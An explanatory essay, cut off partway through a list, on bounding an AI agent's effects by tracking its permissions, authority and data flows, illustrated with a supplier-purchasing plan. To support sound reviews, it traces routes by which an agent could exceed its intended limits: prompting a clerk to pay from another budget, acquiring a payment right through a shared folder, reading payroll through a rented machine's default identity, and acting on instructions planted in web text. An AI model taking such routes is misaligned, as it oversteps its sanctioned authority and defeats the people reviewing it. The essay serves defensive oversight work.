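# Reviewing an AI's plan by tracking its permissions, resources and data flows

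## What a reviewer of permissions and data flows looks at

A reviewer of permissions and data flows vets a computer program, or a plan that a program is about to carry out, by checking which files and services the program can access, how much it can spend, and where the data it reads can end up. The reviewer does not consider the program's purpose or its author's good intentions.

The method comes from operating systems. In the 1960s many people began to share a single computer, and designers needed to protect each user's work from other users' mistakes or malice. In *Protection* (1971), Butler Lampson noted that the same reasons apply just as strongly to programs as to users. Programs have bugs, and people often want to run programs that strangers wrote. The method's main appeal is that an owner can run a program without first understanding it, by restricting what it can access.

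An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal through software tools, for example by reading files, sending messages or buying things. Before it starts, a person or another program may have to approve its plan, and the agent may well be more capable than this reviewer. It may know more about the task and find routes to the goal that the reviewer would never think of, so the reviewer can't learn everything the plan will lead to by reading it carefully, and often the agent can't predict it either. In their survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out that an agent's plan is often incomplete when a user hands over authority, because the agent may choose a resource or tool only after seeing intermediate results.

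Testing does not replace this review. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force, Anderson (1972) discussed the "tiger teams" that tried to break into computer systems to find out how secure they were. Such a team can find a hole, but if it fails to break in, the security of the system is still unknown. No team was known to have failed at the time. Similarly, a trial run of an agent's plan shows only some of the things that can happen, and the reviewer wants to know about all of them.

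However clever the planner is, it can act only through operations that some machinery lets it perform, and for a bounded task a person can usually list them. So instead of relying on prediction, the reviewer works out everything a hostile program could do by combining those operations, and asks whether all of it is tolerable. How far this can replace a detailed model of the world is a separate and harder question.

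Eric Drexler's open agency model is one setting that calls for this kind of review. It proposes organising powerful AI as an institution with separate roles, instead of a single agent that both plans and acts. AI models generate alternative plans, decision-makers compare them and choose, and other systems carry out bounded tasks, each with a scope and a budget. Large human projects are organised the same way. *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a later restatement, says that control comes from the structure of delegation and review and does not depend on governing what the participants think. A reviewer therefore has to decide whether each proposed task's scope and budget are tight enough.

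### The example plan

A small business errand is enough to show how the review works. A company's AI system proposes to do five things:

1. read 40 supplier contracts in a company folder;
2. read the suppliers' web pages;
3. rent one cloud machine (a computer in somebody else's data centre) for at most $200;
4. email a summary to three named suppliers;
5. place one purchase order of at most $5,000.

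Two facts that the plan doesn't mention also matter. The company keeps a payroll file elsewhere in its storage, and a clerk who reads email can pay up to $50,000 from a separate budget.

A reviewer of permissions and data flows would notice two risks in this plan. The system will write to three suppliers after reading contracts that probably contain prices their competitors would like to know. It will also read web pages, whose text outsiders control, before it buys anything. A reviewer who considered only the plan's purpose, which is presumably to get a better deal from suppliers, would approve it.

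### Subjects, resources and permissions

The reviewer first writes down who can do what to what. The "who" is called a subject, which *Paradigm Regained*, by Miller and Shapiro, defines as the finest-grained unit of computation to which a given system can give access rights of its own. Depending on the system, that unit may be a single running program or everything that runs under one person's account. If the company's AI system runs under an employee's account and the storage service cannot distinguish the AI from the employee, the subject is the account, and the reviewer has to count every file the employee can open as one the AI can open too.

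A resource is anything a subject can act on, such as a file, a mailbox, a budget or another program. A permission is a direct right to perform some operation on a resource. Authority also includes what a subject can bring about through others.

Lampson arranged all this in an access matrix, a table with a row for each subject and a column for each resource. Each cell holds the operations that the subject may perform on that resource. In Lampson's own small example, one subject owns a file, can read and write it, and has given two other subjects the right to read it. For the example plan, taken at its word, the part of the matrix that matters looks like this:

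| | Contract folder | Payroll file | Suppliers' web pages | Cloud rental | Email | Purchasing | Separate budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI system | read 40 contracts | none | read | one machine, up to $200 | send a summary to three named suppliers | one order, up to $5,000 | none |
| Clerk | not stated | not stated | not stated | not stated | read | not stated | pay up to $50,000 |

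"None" in the first row has to mean that access controls will block the action. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, made this a design principle: lack of access is the default, and the system lists the conditions under which it grants access. If access were the default, a reviewer would have to think of every resource the AI system should stay away from, and would sooner or later forget one. "Not stated" in the clerk's row means that the reviewer doesn't know what the clerk can do. Until somebody finds out, a cautious reviewer assumes the most that a clerk might plausibly be able to do.

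The cells also have to describe what the controls actually allow, which can be much broader than the plan's wording. Zhou and Zhang describe a user who permits an agent to send one summary to one recipient, Alice. The written policy records this correctly, but the system reduces it to a general permission to send mail when it issues the agent a credential for the mail service. The mail service finds the credential valid and cannot detect that a message to Bob breaks the rule. If the company gives its AI system that sort of credential, the email column should read "send anything to anyone", because the credential does not enforce the intention to email only the three named suppliers.

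A reviewer can also draw the matrix as a protection graph, with an arrow from each subject to each resource it may use. The graph shows the permissions at one moment. Subjects are resources too, since one program can send messages to another, and the graph makes it easier than the table to follow arrows from one subject to the next and see which are connected. Limits need no special notation. Miller and Shapiro treat read-only access to a file as full access to a different object that responds only to read requests. Similarly, the reviewer can draw the $200 limit as a rental service that stops at $200, provided such a service exists and the AI system has no arrow to the unlimited one.

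Most cells of a real matrix are empty, so sensible designers don't store the whole table. One option is to store it by column, keeping with each resource a list of the subjects who may use it, which is called an access control list. The other is to store it by row, giving each subject its own set of entries, each of which pairs a resource with the rights to it. Lampson calls such a pair a capability, a slightly older term that *Early Capability Architectures* traces to Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn of MIT, who used it in 1966 in their design for a hypothetical operating system. (In writing about AI, the word usually means a skill, which is unrelated to the security sense.) A subject must not be able to forge a capability. Saltzer and Schroeder compare it to a ticket that proves, by itself, that whoever presents it may use the resource named on it. A file name offers no such proof, because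 anybody can type the name of the payroll file.

### Copying a file in two ways

How much turns on the difference between a name and a capability is easiest to see in an example that Miller and Shapiro take from Unix, a family of operating systems in which users type commands to a program called the shell. Here are two commands that copy the contents of one file into another:

`cp foo.txt bar.txt`

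`cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`

In the first, the shell starts the program `cp` and passes it only the names of two files, "foo.txt" and "bar.txt". `cp` has to find and open the files itself. Because the user could have typed any two names, `cp` needs the right to read and write every file that the user can. When files are passed by name, it can't do its job with less access than that.

In the second command, the shell opens foo.txt for reading and bar.txt for writing. It then starts `cat` and passes it two file descriptors, which are small numbers that stand for open files and work only for that running program. `cat` doesn't receive or need the file names. The descriptors act as capabilities because each one identifies a file and carries the right to use it.

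On an ordinary Unix system, `cat` still runs with all of the user's access, as `cp` does, though `cat` doesn't need it. On a system that removes unneeded access, a reviewer would see very different risks in the two programs. If a stranger wrote both, a malicious `cp` could put any of the user's files at risk, while a malicious `cat` could only garble one copy of one file.

Step 1 of the example plan has the same two versions. In the first, the company gives the AI system an employee's login and the name of the contract folder. If that employee can open the payroll file, so can the AI system, although payroll appears nowhere in the plan. In the second, a trusted program opens the 40 contracts and passes the AI system 40 read-only references, so no arrow runs from the AI system to the payroll file. A reviewer treats these as different plans, even though they behave identically when nothing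 goes wrong and a plain-English summary would not distinguish them.

The reviewer also looks at data flows, which requires three more terms. A label is a mark on data that records how secret the data is or how far to trust its source. A reference monitor, the central concept in Anderson's report, is a component that checks every access against the list of permissions and that no program can bypass or alter. A covert channel, a term from Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), is a path for information through something not meant to carry it. For example, one program can send a message by varying the load it puts on a machine, and another can read the message from the changes in speed.

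### What makes a bound sound

With the map in hand, the reviewer wants to turn it into a statement about consequences. Let R be the set of everything that can really happen if the plan runs, and B the set of everything that the reviewer's model allows, where the model is the protection graph together with the rules for what subjects can do with their permissions. The bound B is sound if

R ⊆ B,

that is, if everything that can really happen is somewhere in B. B may also contain things that can't happen. People who build tools for analysing programs call this an over-approximation, and *In Defense of Soundiness*, an opinion piece by researchers in that field, gives the usual definition: a sound analysis models every possible execution of a program, and to stay tractable it also models behaviour that occurs in none.

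Nobody knows R, but the reviewer doesn't need to. Let A be the set of outcomes the company could accept. If the reviewer shows that B ⊆ A, then R ⊆ B ⊆ A, and the plan is acceptable whatever the planner intends. The reviewer's work is to compute B from a written list of permissions.

Recent proposals for AI agents have the same form. Zhou and Zhang state the requirement as a subset relation: take every effect that the credentials and enforcement rules allow, express it in the vocabulary of the approved policy, and the result must lie inside the set of effects that the policy permits. Metere (2026), in *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills*, applies the idea to "skills", which are packages of instructions and scripts that an agent can load. If E is the set of effects that a script can really have, an automatic analysis computes a larger set Ê, and a checker then tests whether Ê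 lies within the set D of permissions that the skill declares:

E ⊆ Ê ⊆ D.

This sort of analysis is possible for a script because a script is a fixed text in a known language. Metere doesn't attempt it for the language model that decides when to run the script, where it would be hopeless. Instead, Metere treats the model as an adversary that may request anything, and assumes only that the surrounding software can intercept each request before it takes effect. This is the right way to treat a planner that the reviewer cannot predict, but it relies heavily on D. A skill that declares every permission will pass the test, because the definition allows a skill to declare more than it uses. Metere answers that over-declaring is conspicuous, but that helps only if somebody reads the declaration.

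With a sound bound B, a reviewer can answer "no" or "maybe", but never "yes", when asked whether some effect x is in R. If x is outside B, it is also outside R, so the answer is a reliable "no". If x is inside B, it may or may not be in R, so the answer is "maybe". Miller and Shapiro make this point about a subject who lacks permission to read a file and might acquire it later. With a conservative bound, a reviewer can either rule that out or leave it open.

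In the version of the example plan with 40 read-only references, the AI system can't open the payroll file with the permissions it starts with, because none of them covers that file. The reviewer can only answer "maybe" to whether one supplier's prices could reach another supplier. The AI system can read the contracts and write to three suppliers, so this outcome is in B. The summary might be harmless, but the graph doesn't show what the AI system will choose to write. To get to "no", the reviewer needs either another kind of evidence, such as knowledge of how some program on the path behaves, or a plan with smaller permissions.

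"Maybe" doesn't indicate how likely an outcome is. B includes outcomes that would take a very unlikely sequence of forty steps alongside those that happen every week. This is an advantage against an able planner, which might find the forty steps, but it is also why sound bounds tend to be loose.

A loose bound is still safe, because anything it rules out cannot happen, but it rules out little. The plan lets the AI system spend $200 on a machine and $5,000 on an order, so it can spend at most $5,200 through its own permissions (this excludes what it might get other people to spend). The company's whole bank balance is also a correct bound on that spending, but it doesn't help the reviewer. At the extreme, a reviewer can assume that any plan might do anything, reject them all, and never approve a harmful one. Bertrand Meyer's *Soundness and completeness* gives the example of a bank that stops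 all card fraud by declining every card.

Meyer warns that people stop using an analysis tool when they have to dig for a few real problems among many false alarms. Meyer measures this by precision, the share of reported violations that are real. If a review of the example plan listed 50 possible harms and only 2 of them could actually occur, its precision would be 2/50, or 4 percent. A reviewer who got such a list every morning would probably be approving plans unread within a month, so even a sound list would not protect anyone.

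Meyer also insists that soundness is relative to what one is worried about. Over-approximating a plan's effects is safe for someone who wants to rule out harm, but not for someone who wants a promise that the plan will work. For example, the matrix allows the AI system to place an order, but the supplier may be out of stock. A manager who reads the same B as a forecast of what the plan will achieve is misusing it.

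An easy way to tighten a bound without losing soundness is to combine it with another. If R ⊆ B₁ and R ⊆ B₂, then R lies in the overlap of B₁ and B₂. For example, the purchasing system might restrict the AI system to a single order of any value, while the finance department caps the account at $5,000 but allows any number of orders. Neither bound is much use alone, but together they limit the AI system to one order of at most $5,000. Each bound rests on its own assumptions, and the overlap is sound only if all of them hold.

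Those assumptions deserve more suspicion than the set theory, because R ⊆ B is a claim about the world and a proof can only cover the model. *In Defense of Soundiness* reports that all known realistic tools for analysing whole programs made some deliberately unsound choices. Its best example is `eval`, a JavaScript instruction that runs a piece of text as a program. Because that text could do anything, a sound tool would have to assume that it does everything, which would make the results useless. A practical tool may therefore assume that `eval` does nothing unless it can work out the text in advance, even though few large JavaScript programs avoid `eval`. The paper accepts this compromise but argues that anyone who publishes an analysis should state openly which behaviour it leaves out, rather than bury it in a footnote.

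Descriptions of tools for AI agents should be equally candid. *FAVA* (2026) describes a system that uses an automatic constraint solver to check an agent's data flows and grants of access against a policy. Its soundness theorem shows that, for a validated, finite permission graph, any access the solver authorises will satisfy every rule encoded in the policy. Somebody else must establish that the graph matches the company's computers, and it can stop matching later. Zhou and Zhang describe a tool that begins to forward its data to an outside service while its name and accepted arguments stay the same. The reviewer's map doesn't change, but R has grown, so an earlier "no" may now be false.

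Soundness always depends on assumptions, and a reviewer should ask what they are. The "no" on the payroll file is sound, roughly, if the storage service checks every request, a reference to a contract cannot be turned into a reference to something else, and nobody in the payroll department has ever saved a spreadsheet in the contracts folder.

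## Working out everything the plan's permissions let it cause

According to the access matrix, the AI system in the example plan can spend $5,200. The clerk's $50,000 is in another row. But the clerk reads email, so the AI system may be able to get the clerk to spend that money without having permission to spend it itself. A reviewer who checks only the matrix will miss this possibility.

To catch it, the reviewer lists the starting permissions, draws them as a protection graph, adds every program and person the plan could act through, and works out what the AI system can reach. The matrix already contains the list and most of the graph. The remaining work depends on the difference between permission and authority.

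### Permission and authority

Authority, unlike permission, includes what a program can cause through others. The two words are near synonyms in ordinary English, and Nicol (2026) proposed merging them in *Permity*, a thread on a mailing list about capabilities. Alan Karp replied with the example of a web server. Only the administrator and the server have permission to read the file that holds a site's home page, so somebody who looked only at permissions might think secrets would be safe there. But the server sends the file's contents to anyone who asks, so visitors have the authority to see them without having permission to read the file.

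Karp added that authority can change while permissions stay the same, because authority depends on how the program at the other end behaves. If a manager tells the clerk to start paying small invoices without checking them, the AI system's authority grows, even though nobody has edited the matrix.

The distinction goes back to Bishop and Snyder's *The Transfer of Information and Authority in a Protection System* (1979), which drew it for information and, confusingly, used "authority" for the direct right. In their example, Charlie has a private file, and Baker and Charlie can both read and write a shared mailbox. Charlie copies the file into the mailbox and Baker reads the copy. Bishop and Snyder call this a de facto acquisition, as opposed to a de jure one, in which Baker would use a direct right to the file. They point out that a copy is less valuable than the file, since it may be incomplete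 and doesn't include later updates, but it can still reveal what someone wanted to keep secret.

Miller and Shapiro adapted the distinction between permission and authority to cover effects of every kind. *Robust Composition* (Miller, 2006) defines both terms informally, and *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) proposes formal definitions for a small programming language. The 2016 paper distinguishes current from eventual permission and authority. It also distinguishes bounds that use a program's behaviour from bounds that use only the shape of the graph.

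Drossopoulou's slides *Reasoning for Open Systems*, on work with the same co-authors, show how authority can be formalised. They define WillAffect(o, o′) to hold if execution can reach a state in which object o is running, and then a later state in which some part of o′ has changed. As written, the definition only requires the change to come after o runs, so it also counts changes that o did nothing to cause. This overcounting errs on the safe side for a reviewer who wants to rule effects out.

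### How access spreads

A protection graph shows permissions at one moment, but the plan will run for hours, so the reviewer needs rules for how the graph can change. Miller, Yee and Shapiro complain in *Capability Myths Demolished* that people usually learn the access matrix without such rules, although small differences in the rules can change the security of the whole system.

The object-capability model has unusually simple rules. Programs in it can affect each other only by sending messages along references they hold, and a program can come to hold a reference in four ways:

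- **Initial conditions:** it held the reference when the analysis began.
- **Parenthood:** it created the thing referred to, and so received the first reference to it.
- **Endowment:** its creator gave it some of the creator's own references at birth.
- **Introduction:** another program, which held references to both parties, sent it the reference in a message.

In the example plan, the AI system holds 40 references to contracts as an initial condition. If it starts a helper program, it gets a reference to the helper by parenthood. It can endow the helper with ten of its contract references and later introduce the helper to the mail service.

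Miller and Shapiro sum up the rules as "only connectivity begets connectivity". Suppose two groups of programs hold no references to each other. A newly created program starts out connected only to its creator's group, because all its initial references come from that group. Introducing a program in one group to a program in the other would require a program that already held references to both, and none exists. Since no single step can connect the groups, no sequence of steps can. The proof doesn't depend on what the programs compute, so it holds however clever they are.

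This makes reachability a sound method. If no path in the graph connects the AI system to a resource, then under these rules the system can neither gain access to that resource nor affect it through other programs. A reviewer can't rely on the direction of the arrows between active programs. If program Bob holds a reference to program Alice but Alice holds none to Bob, Alice can't contact Bob first, but Bob can send Alice a reference to itself, and a reviewer who assumes that every program may misbehave has to assume that Bob will do this.

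Miller and Shapiro restrict the claim to overt effects, which travel by messages the system permits, and exclude covert channels. The claim fails wherever programs can get around the references. In C++, for example, a program can forge a reference by turning an ordinary number into a pointer. In Java, two programs can communicate through a shared global variable even if neither holds a reference to the other.

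An office fits the model less well than either language does. Anyone can guess an email address, so a sender doesn't need an introduction. If the AI system can send unrestricted mail, the reviewer should draw an arrow from it to everyone who has a mailbox.

### What the example plan can reach

The reviewer must first decide which parts of the system to trust. Miller and Shapiro call the trusted part the base system, and everything outside it has to follow its rules. Suppose the company's mail, rental and purchasing services are in the base system and enforce the plan's limits, including the limit of three named recipients. The reviewer then treats everyone else as an intermediary who might do anything they have permission to do.

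The computation is an ordinary graph search. The reviewer marks everything the AI system can act on, then everything that the newly marked people and programs can act on, and continues until a round adds no new marks.

| Round | Newly reached | Route | Company money within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Contracts, web pages, and the mail, rental and purchasing services | The AI system's own permissions | $5,200 |
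| 2 | Three suppliers and one rented machine | Email, the purchase order and the rental | $5,200 |
| 3 | The clerk | A supplier writes to the clerk | $5,200 |
| 4 | The separate budget | The clerk pays | $55,200 |

The total is $200 + $5,000 + $50,000 = $55,200. This is an arrangement-only bound: it depends on who can act on what, and assumes nothing about how any intermediary will behave. It is only as good as the list of intermediaries, since a manager who reads email and carries a company card would raise it. (The rented machine can probably send email too, and what the AI system might gain from such things on the way needs its own accounting.)

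Limiting the AI system to three recipients made the path longer but did not lower the bound, because a supplier can forward a message to the clerk. Bishop and Snyder also assume that everyone cooperates in the transfer, and they concede that this assumption may be prudent but is perhaps not very realistic. They suggest counting the participants a transfer needs, since many collaborators are harder to enlist than a few. By that count the restriction helps a little, because the path now takes two people instead of one.

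The count is weaker protection than it looks, because participants can help without knowing it. In another of Bishop and Snyder's examples, Charlie puts a file in the mailbox for Baker, perhaps believing that only Baker will see it. A third user, Abel, has the right to take permissions from Baker, uses it to get access to the mailbox, and reads the file. A supplier who forwards a query about an unpaid invoice would also be helping unknowingly.

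The payroll file also needs rechecking. The AI system still can't open it with its 40 read-only references, but the matrix doesn't show whether the clerk can, so a cautious reviewer assumes the clerk can. The clerk could then email the file to a supplier, who could put the contents on a web page that the AI system could read.

Bishop and Snyder give an exact test for relays of this kind. Information can travel from a source to a reader if a chain connects them and, at every link, either the member nearer the reader reads from the other, or the other writes to it. The one reading or writing must be an active subject. Two adjacent files would break the chain, because a file can't copy itself. The payroll chain passes the test because the AI system reads the page, the supplier writes the page and reads an inbox, and the clerk writes to that inbox and reads the payroll file. So nobody can tell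 whether the AI system could learn what is in the file until somebody checks what the clerk can open.

### When an exact answer is possible

A reviewer can search a graph of a dozen nodes by hand. In a large organisation with elaborate rules about who may pass which rights to whom, the reviewer would like a program to decide whether a given subject can ever obtain a given right. Computer scientists call this problem the safety question. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) proved in *Protection in Operating Systems* that no algorithm can solve it for every system.

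Their model is an access matrix with a finite list of commands. A command checks whether certain rights are present in certain cells. If they are, it runs a fixed series of operations, which can enter or delete rights and create or destroy subjects and objects. The matrix is unsafe for a right if some sequence of commands can enter that right in a cell that didn't hold it.

The proof uses Turing machines. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that has a finite number of internal states and a head that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. No algorithm can tell, for every such machine, whether it will ever enter a given final state. Harrison and colleagues showed how to build a protection system that imitates any of them:

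1. Each tape cell becomes a subject, and each subject owns the next one, which keeps the cells in order.
2. The symbol in a cell becomes a right that the subject holds over itself.
3. The machine's current state becomes another such right, held by the subject where the head is.
4. Each instruction becomes a command. Take the instruction "in state q, on reading X, write Y, move left and enter state p". The command checks that subject s owns s′ and that s′ holds q and X over itself. It then replaces X with Y at s′, deletes q there, and enters p at s.
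5. When the head moves beyond the last cell used so far, the command also creates a new subject.

The right that stands for the final state appears in the matrix exactly when the machine enters that state. An algorithm for the safety question could therefore also determine whether any given Turing machine reaches its final state, which no algorithm can do.

The proof needs an unlimited supply of new subjects. If no command can create anything, an algorithm can answer the question, but Harrison and colleagues showed that the problem is complete for polynomial space, so solving it probably takes exponential time. They also found an algorithm for systems in which every command performs a single operation, but considered such systems too restricted to be interesting. Tripunitara and Li later found a mistake in the analysis of how hard that case is, and supplied a corrected proof in *The Foundational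 work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*.

Miller and Shapiro explain in a footnote that the 1976 paper shows it is "depressingly easy" to design rules for which the spread of permissions is undecidable, but leaves open that it is decidable for other rules. They are correcting a common reading of the result, that nobody can ever calculate how permissions will spread. They cite three protection systems for which researchers had proved safety decidable.

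In *On Safety in Discretionary Access Control*, Li and Tripunitara dispute a version of the same myth. Under discretionary access control, owners decide who else may use their resources, and some researchers had invented new schemes because they believed that safety was undecidable in the existing ones. Li and Tripunitara give an algorithm that decides safety in one of the oldest schemes, by Graham and Denning, in time proportional to the cube of the input's size.

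The best-known decidable rules are those of the take-grant model. Its graph has ordinary rights such as read and write, and two special ones, take (t) and grant (g). An active subject x can change the graph in four ways:

- **Take:** if x has t over y, x can acquire any right that y holds.
- **Grant:** if x has g over y, x can give y any right that x holds.
- **Create:** x can create a new node, with whatever rights over it x likes.
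- **Remove:** x can give up rights of its own.

Suppose that the AI system has g over the clerk, because it can share documents with the clerk, and that the clerk has the right to pay from the separate budget. Neither has t over the other. The AI system can still end up with the right to pay:

1. The AI system creates a shared folder, with t and g over it.
2. It grants the clerk g over the folder.
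3. The clerk grants the folder the right to pay (for instance, by saving the budget's login details there).
4. The AI system takes the right to pay from the folder.

Bishop and Snyder run the same four steps with a different right, and note that the transfer would be impossible without the create rule. The AI system started with only an outgoing grant arrow and used it to acquire a right for itself. In a graph of active subjects, a subject can acquire a right exactly when a chain of take and grant arrows, pointing in either direction, connects it to a subject that holds that right. Passive files complicate the condition, but Lipton and Snyder showed in *A linear time algorithm for deciding subject security* (1977) that checking it still takes time proportional only to the size of the graph. The model is coarse, however, because a subject with g over another can pass on every right it holds.

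Even when the exact question is undecidable, a reviewer can compute a sound bound. The commands of Harrison and colleagues can check whether rights are present but not whether they are absent. The reviewer can therefore assume that nobody ever deletes a right, and let one stand-in node hold everything that any newly created node might receive. Both simplifications can only add possibilities. The matrix now has a fixed size and only gains entries, so the calculation has to stop. The result will sometimes be "maybe" when the correct answer is "no".

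### Using what a program is known to do

Arrangement-only bounds are often too loose to be useful, because they treat the programs that enforce security as though they were hostile too. The standard example is the Caretaker, which Redell described in 1974. Alice wants to let Bob use Carol, a program or resource, but also wants to be able to end the arrangement. A capability can't be taken back from whoever holds it. So Alice gives Bob a reference to a forwarder, which passes his messages on to Carol, and keeps a switch that turns the forwarder off. In Python it would look roughly like this:

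```
def make_caretaker(target):
    box = {"target": target}
    def forward(message):
        return box["target"](message)
    def revoke():
        box["target"] = None
    return forward, revoke
```

Bob receives `forward` and Alice keeps `revoke`. When Alice uses `revoke`, Bob and anyone he has shared the forwarder with lose access to Carol at the same moment.

Somebody who looks only at permissions will miss that Bob can use Carol, because he only ever has permission to use the forwarder. Miller and Shapiro discuss a proposal by Karger and Herbert to give a security officer, after an incident, a list of everyone with access to the compromised resource. If Carol were the compromised resource, Bob would be missing from that list, although he could have been using Carol for months. This can happen without anyone being malicious, since Alice has followed good practice.

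An arrangement-only analysis includes Bob, because a path runs from him through the forwarder to Carol. But it must also allow for the forwarder giving Bob a direct reference to Carol, which would make revocation useless. The reviewer has to read the forwarder's code to rule that out, and the code passes messages along without ever giving out its reference to Carol. This produces a partially behavioural bound, which is tighter because it relies on what some of the programs are known to do.

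It also brings new assumptions. `forward` returns whatever Carol replies, so the bound fails if she ever replies with a reference to herself. The bound also fails if the language lets Bob inspect the function's internals and pull out the target, as ordinary Python does.

Devriese (2016), in *Reasoning about Object Capabilities using Logical Relations and Effect Parametricity*, called bounds based only on the graph's shape "fundamentally insufficient" for reasoning about code of this kind. Drossopoulou's slides show what a more exact method can prove. In their example, a web page is a tree of nodes, and a program with a reference to one node can climb to its parent and from there change the whole tree. A proxy for a node lets its user climb only a set number of levels. Five nodes are linked in a chain, and the main program gives unexamined code a proxy for the fourth, with a limit of one level.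 The proxy's specification is enough to prove that the top two nodes will stay unchanged, whatever the unexamined code does. But if a programmer adds a method to the proxy that returns the node's parent, the proxy no longer meets the specification.

Miller and Shapiro recommend arrangement-only reasoning for potential adversaries, and behavioural reasoning for programs we have some reason to think we understand. By that rule, a reviewer should use arrangement-only reasoning for the AI system and the suppliers, and can use behavioural reasoning for a ten-line forwarder. It is less clear which to use for the clerk.

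### The confused deputy

Trusting an intermediary can go wrong even when the intermediary is honest. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a "nearly true" story about a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold computer time. The compiler recorded usage statistics in a file called STAT in the directory SYSX, so the company gave it a licence to write any file in SYSX. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named BILL, a file in SYSX that held the company's billing records. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had a licence for that directory, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

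The user had no permission to write to BILL, so a list of permissions would have shown nothing wrong. An arrangement-only analysis would have correctly given the answer "maybe", because a path ran from the user through the compiler to the file. A reviewer who used knowledge of the compiler's behaviour to tighten that bound might well have got it wrong. By Hardy's account, the code for the debugging output was correct when it was written and became wrong when the company added the licence. Reviewers therefore have to rework any bound that relies on a program's behaviour whenever the program's permissions change.

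Hardy's diagnosis was that the compiler had authority from two sources and couldn't keep them separate. Tymshare first added a way for a program to specify which of two authorities it was using, but some programs soon needed more than two. With capabilities, the compiler would hold a reference to STAT, and the user would supply a reference to the output file. A user without access to BILL couldn't supply a reference to it, so even a malicious compiler would have no way to reach BILL and overwrite it.

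Gallo (2026), in *Proof-of-Continuity*, reduces the problem to four conditions: a user lacks some privilege, a deputy has it, the user sends the deputy a request, and the deputy exercises the privilege because of it. All four would hold if the clerk paid a bill because of an email from the AI system. They might also hold with the AI system as the deputy, if text on a supplier's web page led it to place an order. Gallo is concerned with agents like this AI system, which hold permissions from several sources and may use the wrong one.

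Karp's web server also seems to meet the four conditions, even though there is nothing wrong with a web server showing people a home page. Gallo avoids this problem by letting a user's privileges include operations that the user is entitled to cause through others. Mark Miller made a similar point in Nicol's thread, describing the confused deputy as one of many cases in which actual authority exceeds intended authority. Both versions require somebody to write down what each party is supposed to be able to cause. For the example plan, that means deciding whether the AI system's work should ever lead the clerk to pay anything.

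### Can the reviewer rely on the clerk?

Suppose the company says no, and adds that the clerk pays only orders that a finance manager has countersigned. If that is reliably true, and this plan will not lead the manager to countersign anything, the separate budget can be left out of the calculation. The partially behavioural bound is then $5,200, which equals the sum of the AI system's own spending permissions.

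The clerk should stay in the graph at this point. Harrison and colleagues suggested deleting "reliable" subjects before asking whether a right can leak, but Li and Tripunitara object that a trusted subject may still serve as an intermediary. They keep trusted subjects in the system and assume only that these subjects won't start any changes themselves. In the example, the promise about countersigned orders covers payments but not what the clerk might attach to an email, so the possible route to the payroll file remains.

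The best evidence for the promise would be that the clerk cannot break it. If the bank rejects any payment without a second signature, the reviewer can redraw the clerk's permission as "pay countersigned orders" and stop relying on the clerk's habits. The $200 and $5,000 limits already depend on software in this way. The reviewer should still check whether any emergency procedure skips the signature, and whether the clerk can change who is allowed to sign.

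The manager also reads email, which makes them another intermediary. A countersignature protects the budget only if the manager checks the order against something the AI system couldn't have influenced, such as a budget approved before the plan began or a phone call to the supplier on a number already on file. If the manager signs whatever the clerk forwards, the bound goes back to $55,200.

Past payments are weaker evidence. Suppose an auditor picks 300 at random and finds a countersignature on every one. If the clerk had let through one payment in a hundred without a countersignature, a sample of that size would still miss them all about 5 percent of the time. More importantly, the past payments were responses to ordinary requests, and an able planner could look for an unusual request that gets through. How people respond to persuasive messages from AI systems is a separate empirical question.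 If the company can offer only a clean audit and a written policy, the reviewer should report $55,200.

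## Accounting for permissions and resources gained on the way

The $55,200 bound came from a list of what the AI system and the people around it could do before the plan started. During a plan that runs for hours, the system may open accounts, receive passwords, rent machines, or start helper agents and give them work. Any of these may provide access that isn't on the list, so the bound can become wrong while the plan is running.

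This can happen in step 3 of the example plan, when the AI system rents one cloud machine for $200. The price, the machine and the receipt all match the order. But a cloud machine can come with an identity, an account that programs on the machine use to request data from other services. Suppose the company's cloud settings give every new machine a default identity that can read all company storage, including the payroll file. The AI system can run programs on the machine, so it can now read the payroll file, although its own references still cover only the 40 contracts.

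The object-capability rules don't prevent this, because the rental service created the machine and gave it an identity that the AI system never held. A reviewer who treated the rental service as an untrusted intermediary would have drawn an arrow from it to company storage, which would have put payroll inside the bound. The earlier calculation assumed the service would enforce the plan's limits, but those limits covered only the number of machines and the price.

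Some cloud providers already separate the two decisions. As Zhu and Wang (2026) note in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, Amazon's cloud has one permission for launching a machine and another for attaching an identity to it, and Google's has a similar rule. Zhu and Wang want a general version that also covers passwords, free accounts and new helper agents.

### Approving a purchase and approving its use

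Zhu and Wang argue that approving a purchase doesn't settle whether an agent may use what arrives. They prove that a monitor that sees only the transaction record can't decide well whether to allow that use. The record shows who made the request, the service, the amount, the credential, the signed order, the item description and the receipt. Suppose two purchases have identical records, but one machine's identity can read only the task's own files, while the other's can read all company storage. The company's policy allows the first machine and forbids the second.

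A monitor that receives only z must give the same answer in both cases. If it accepts, it allows the forbidden machine, so it is unsound. If it refuses, or reports that it can't decide, it rejects a machine that the policy allows, so it is incomplete. No monitor of this kind can be both sound and complete, but it can be sound if it refuses every purchase, like the bank in Meyer's example that declines every card.

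Somebody can inspect what the provider delivered, or the company can make sure beforehand that nothing the provider might deliver exceeds a known limit. For example, if the company configures its cloud account so that no machine can ever have an identity with access to storage, the transaction record is enough to rule out this route to payroll.

The proof is short and hard to dispute, but it matters only if real transaction records leave out what the delivered thing can do. Zhu and Wang checked 32 public documents and record formats from five sources, including protocols for payments and for communication between agents, for the 39 facts that their own design needs. Of the 1,248 facts they looked for (39 in each of the 32), 1,230 were missing. A poor score was likely because the list of facts came from their design. Still, an order at best records what the buyer asked for, and the provider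 may deliver something else.

Their solution places a broker, a trusted program, between the agent and the provider, and splits an acquisition into six stages. For the rented machine they would go like this:

1. **Propose.** The AI system asks for a machine of a stated kind, and the broker checks the request against the task's limits.
2. **Reserve.** The broker sets aside $200.
3. **Dispatch.** The broker sends the order to the provider.
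4. **Quarantine.** The machine arrives switched off or behind a gateway, and the AI system has no way to use it yet.
5. **Resolve.** A program called a resolver asks the provider what the machine can actually do, including what its identity can read and which networks it can contact.
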